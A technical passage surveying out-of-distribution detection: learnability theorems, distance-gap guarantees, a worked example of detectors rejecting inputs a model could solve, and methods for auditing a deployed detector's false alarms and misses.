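Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use learning theory to study whether any algorithm could do better. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends their 2022 conference paper. They consider a set of possible situations, each with its own familiar distribution and OOD distribution. They call OOD detection learnable over that set if some algorithm, given only familiar data, approaches the lowest error possible for its family of rules, at a rate that holds in every situation.

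OOD detection is not learnable if the in-distribution and OOD distributions may overlap without restriction. In the extreme case where they are identical, the best rule is to accept everything when 1% of inputs are OOD and to reject everything when 99% are. The training data look the same in both cases, so no algorithm can choose correctly in both.

Ruling out overlap is not enough, because OOD inputs could still lie in any gap between the training examples. Fang and colleagues prove that detection remains unlearnable over all non-overlapping situations if the family of rules has a finite VC dimension, can reject any point and can accept infinitely many. Ordinary neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension. For sufficiently large fully connected networks, detection becomes learnable in this setting exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. The set of possible images the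 size of those in CIFAR-10 meets this condition, but it contains about 10^7398 images, so the guarantee has little practical value. Fang and colleagues conclude that no single algorithm will work in every situation.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) disproves one of Fang and colleagues' conjectures but also gives more encouraging results. It shows that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can keep its expected error below α(1 − α) in every non-overlapping situation, where α is the share of inputs that are OOD. For α = 0.01, this bound is 0.0099, slightly below the error of 0.01 for a system that accepts everything.

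Detection is easier if the builder knows that familiar and OOD inputs are always more than some distance τ apart. A detector can then accept inputs within τ of a training example and reject all others. This nearest-neighbour detector has a closed acceptance region and never accepts an OOD input. The share of familiar inputs it rejects shrinks to zero as the training set grows.

If the familiar data also fit inside a region of known size, the builder can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Suppose they lie in a square with sides of 4, and τ = 1. We can divide the square into 36 cells, each less than 1 from corner to corner, so the detector accepts every input in a cell that contains a training example. With about 1,300 examples, it rejects less than 1% of familiar inputs on average, whatever their distribution. For a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 4, the same calculation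 gives about 5 trillion examples.

Garov and Chaudhuri obtain similar guarantees for non-overlapping distributions without a gap, provided that the familiar or the OOD density cannot change too abruptly. Each guarantee requires prior knowledge of either the gap or how fast the density can change. Held-out normal data can set the false alarm rate, but they contain no information about where OOD inputs begin.

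### Rejecting inputs that a model could handle

A detector can also reject an input far from the training data even when those data determine the correct answer. *Exactness at Inference* gives the example of sin(x² + y²), with 1,200 training points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin and test points between 2.2 and 4 units away.

The function depends only on u = x² + y² and repeats whenever u increases by 2π, or about 6.28. The training points cover values of u from 1 to 4.84. A test point with u = 9 therefore has the same answer as a training point with u = 2.72. Anyone who knows the period can find the answer this way for 56.3% of the test points, but a nearest-neighbour detector abstained on all of them.

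Distance ranked the points in the wrong order. Points whose answers followed from the data and the period were on average 1.16 from the nearest training point, compared with 0.82 for the others. Disagreement among six neural networks was also higher on the points with determined answers, at 0.78 compared with 0.57 on the others.

Whether these rejections were needless depends on the model behind the detector. Rejecting the six networks' predictions was right, because their average error on the determined points was 4.43, while the function's values stay between −1 and 1. The rejections were needless only for a system that had found the rule, such as the study's symbolic search, whose error on those points was about 10^(−16). That search had the sine function among its building blocks and failed to find the rule without it.

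For image classifiers, the more common case is a familiar object in an unfamiliar style. A builder can check how many of the rejected inputs the classifier would have labelled correctly. Training on outliers may also make the classifier less accurate on such images. Li and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.

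For models that predict numbers, the corresponding test is whether the rejected predictions have large errors. *MOOD* (2026) ran this test on models that predict the properties of materials. Rejecting predictions at random scored 0, and rejecting them in order of error, largest first, scored 1. The detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37, so they accepted most of the unreliable predictions.

### Checking a detector in use

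All these experiments used benchmarks or artificial functions, for which the researchers knew the right answers. The experiments do not measure how well a detector works in a hospital, computer network or factory, where nobody knows in advance which inputs are OOD. One way to measure this is to run the detector for a trial period without acting on its rejections, and have people check a sample of its decisions.

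False alarms are easy to count in such a trial, because people can review all the rejected inputs. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez make this review easier with a tree that identifies which feature fell outside its training range.

Missed OOD inputs are much harder to count. In the base-rate example, the detector accepts 9,425 inputs, and 20 of them are OOD. A random sample of 500 accepted inputs would contain about one of these 20 on average, and none about a third of the time. Reviewers can find more by checking accepted inputs with scores just below the threshold, but they will miss any OOD input that scores far below it.

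The overall rejection rate can't reliably replace checking the rejections themselves. The detector in the example rejects 5.75% of all inputs, compared with the 5% expected if every input were normal. With 999 held-out inputs, chance alone typically shifts the rejection rate for normal inputs by 0.7 percentage points. A builder could therefore easily mistake the effect of 100 OOD inputs for an error in the threshold.
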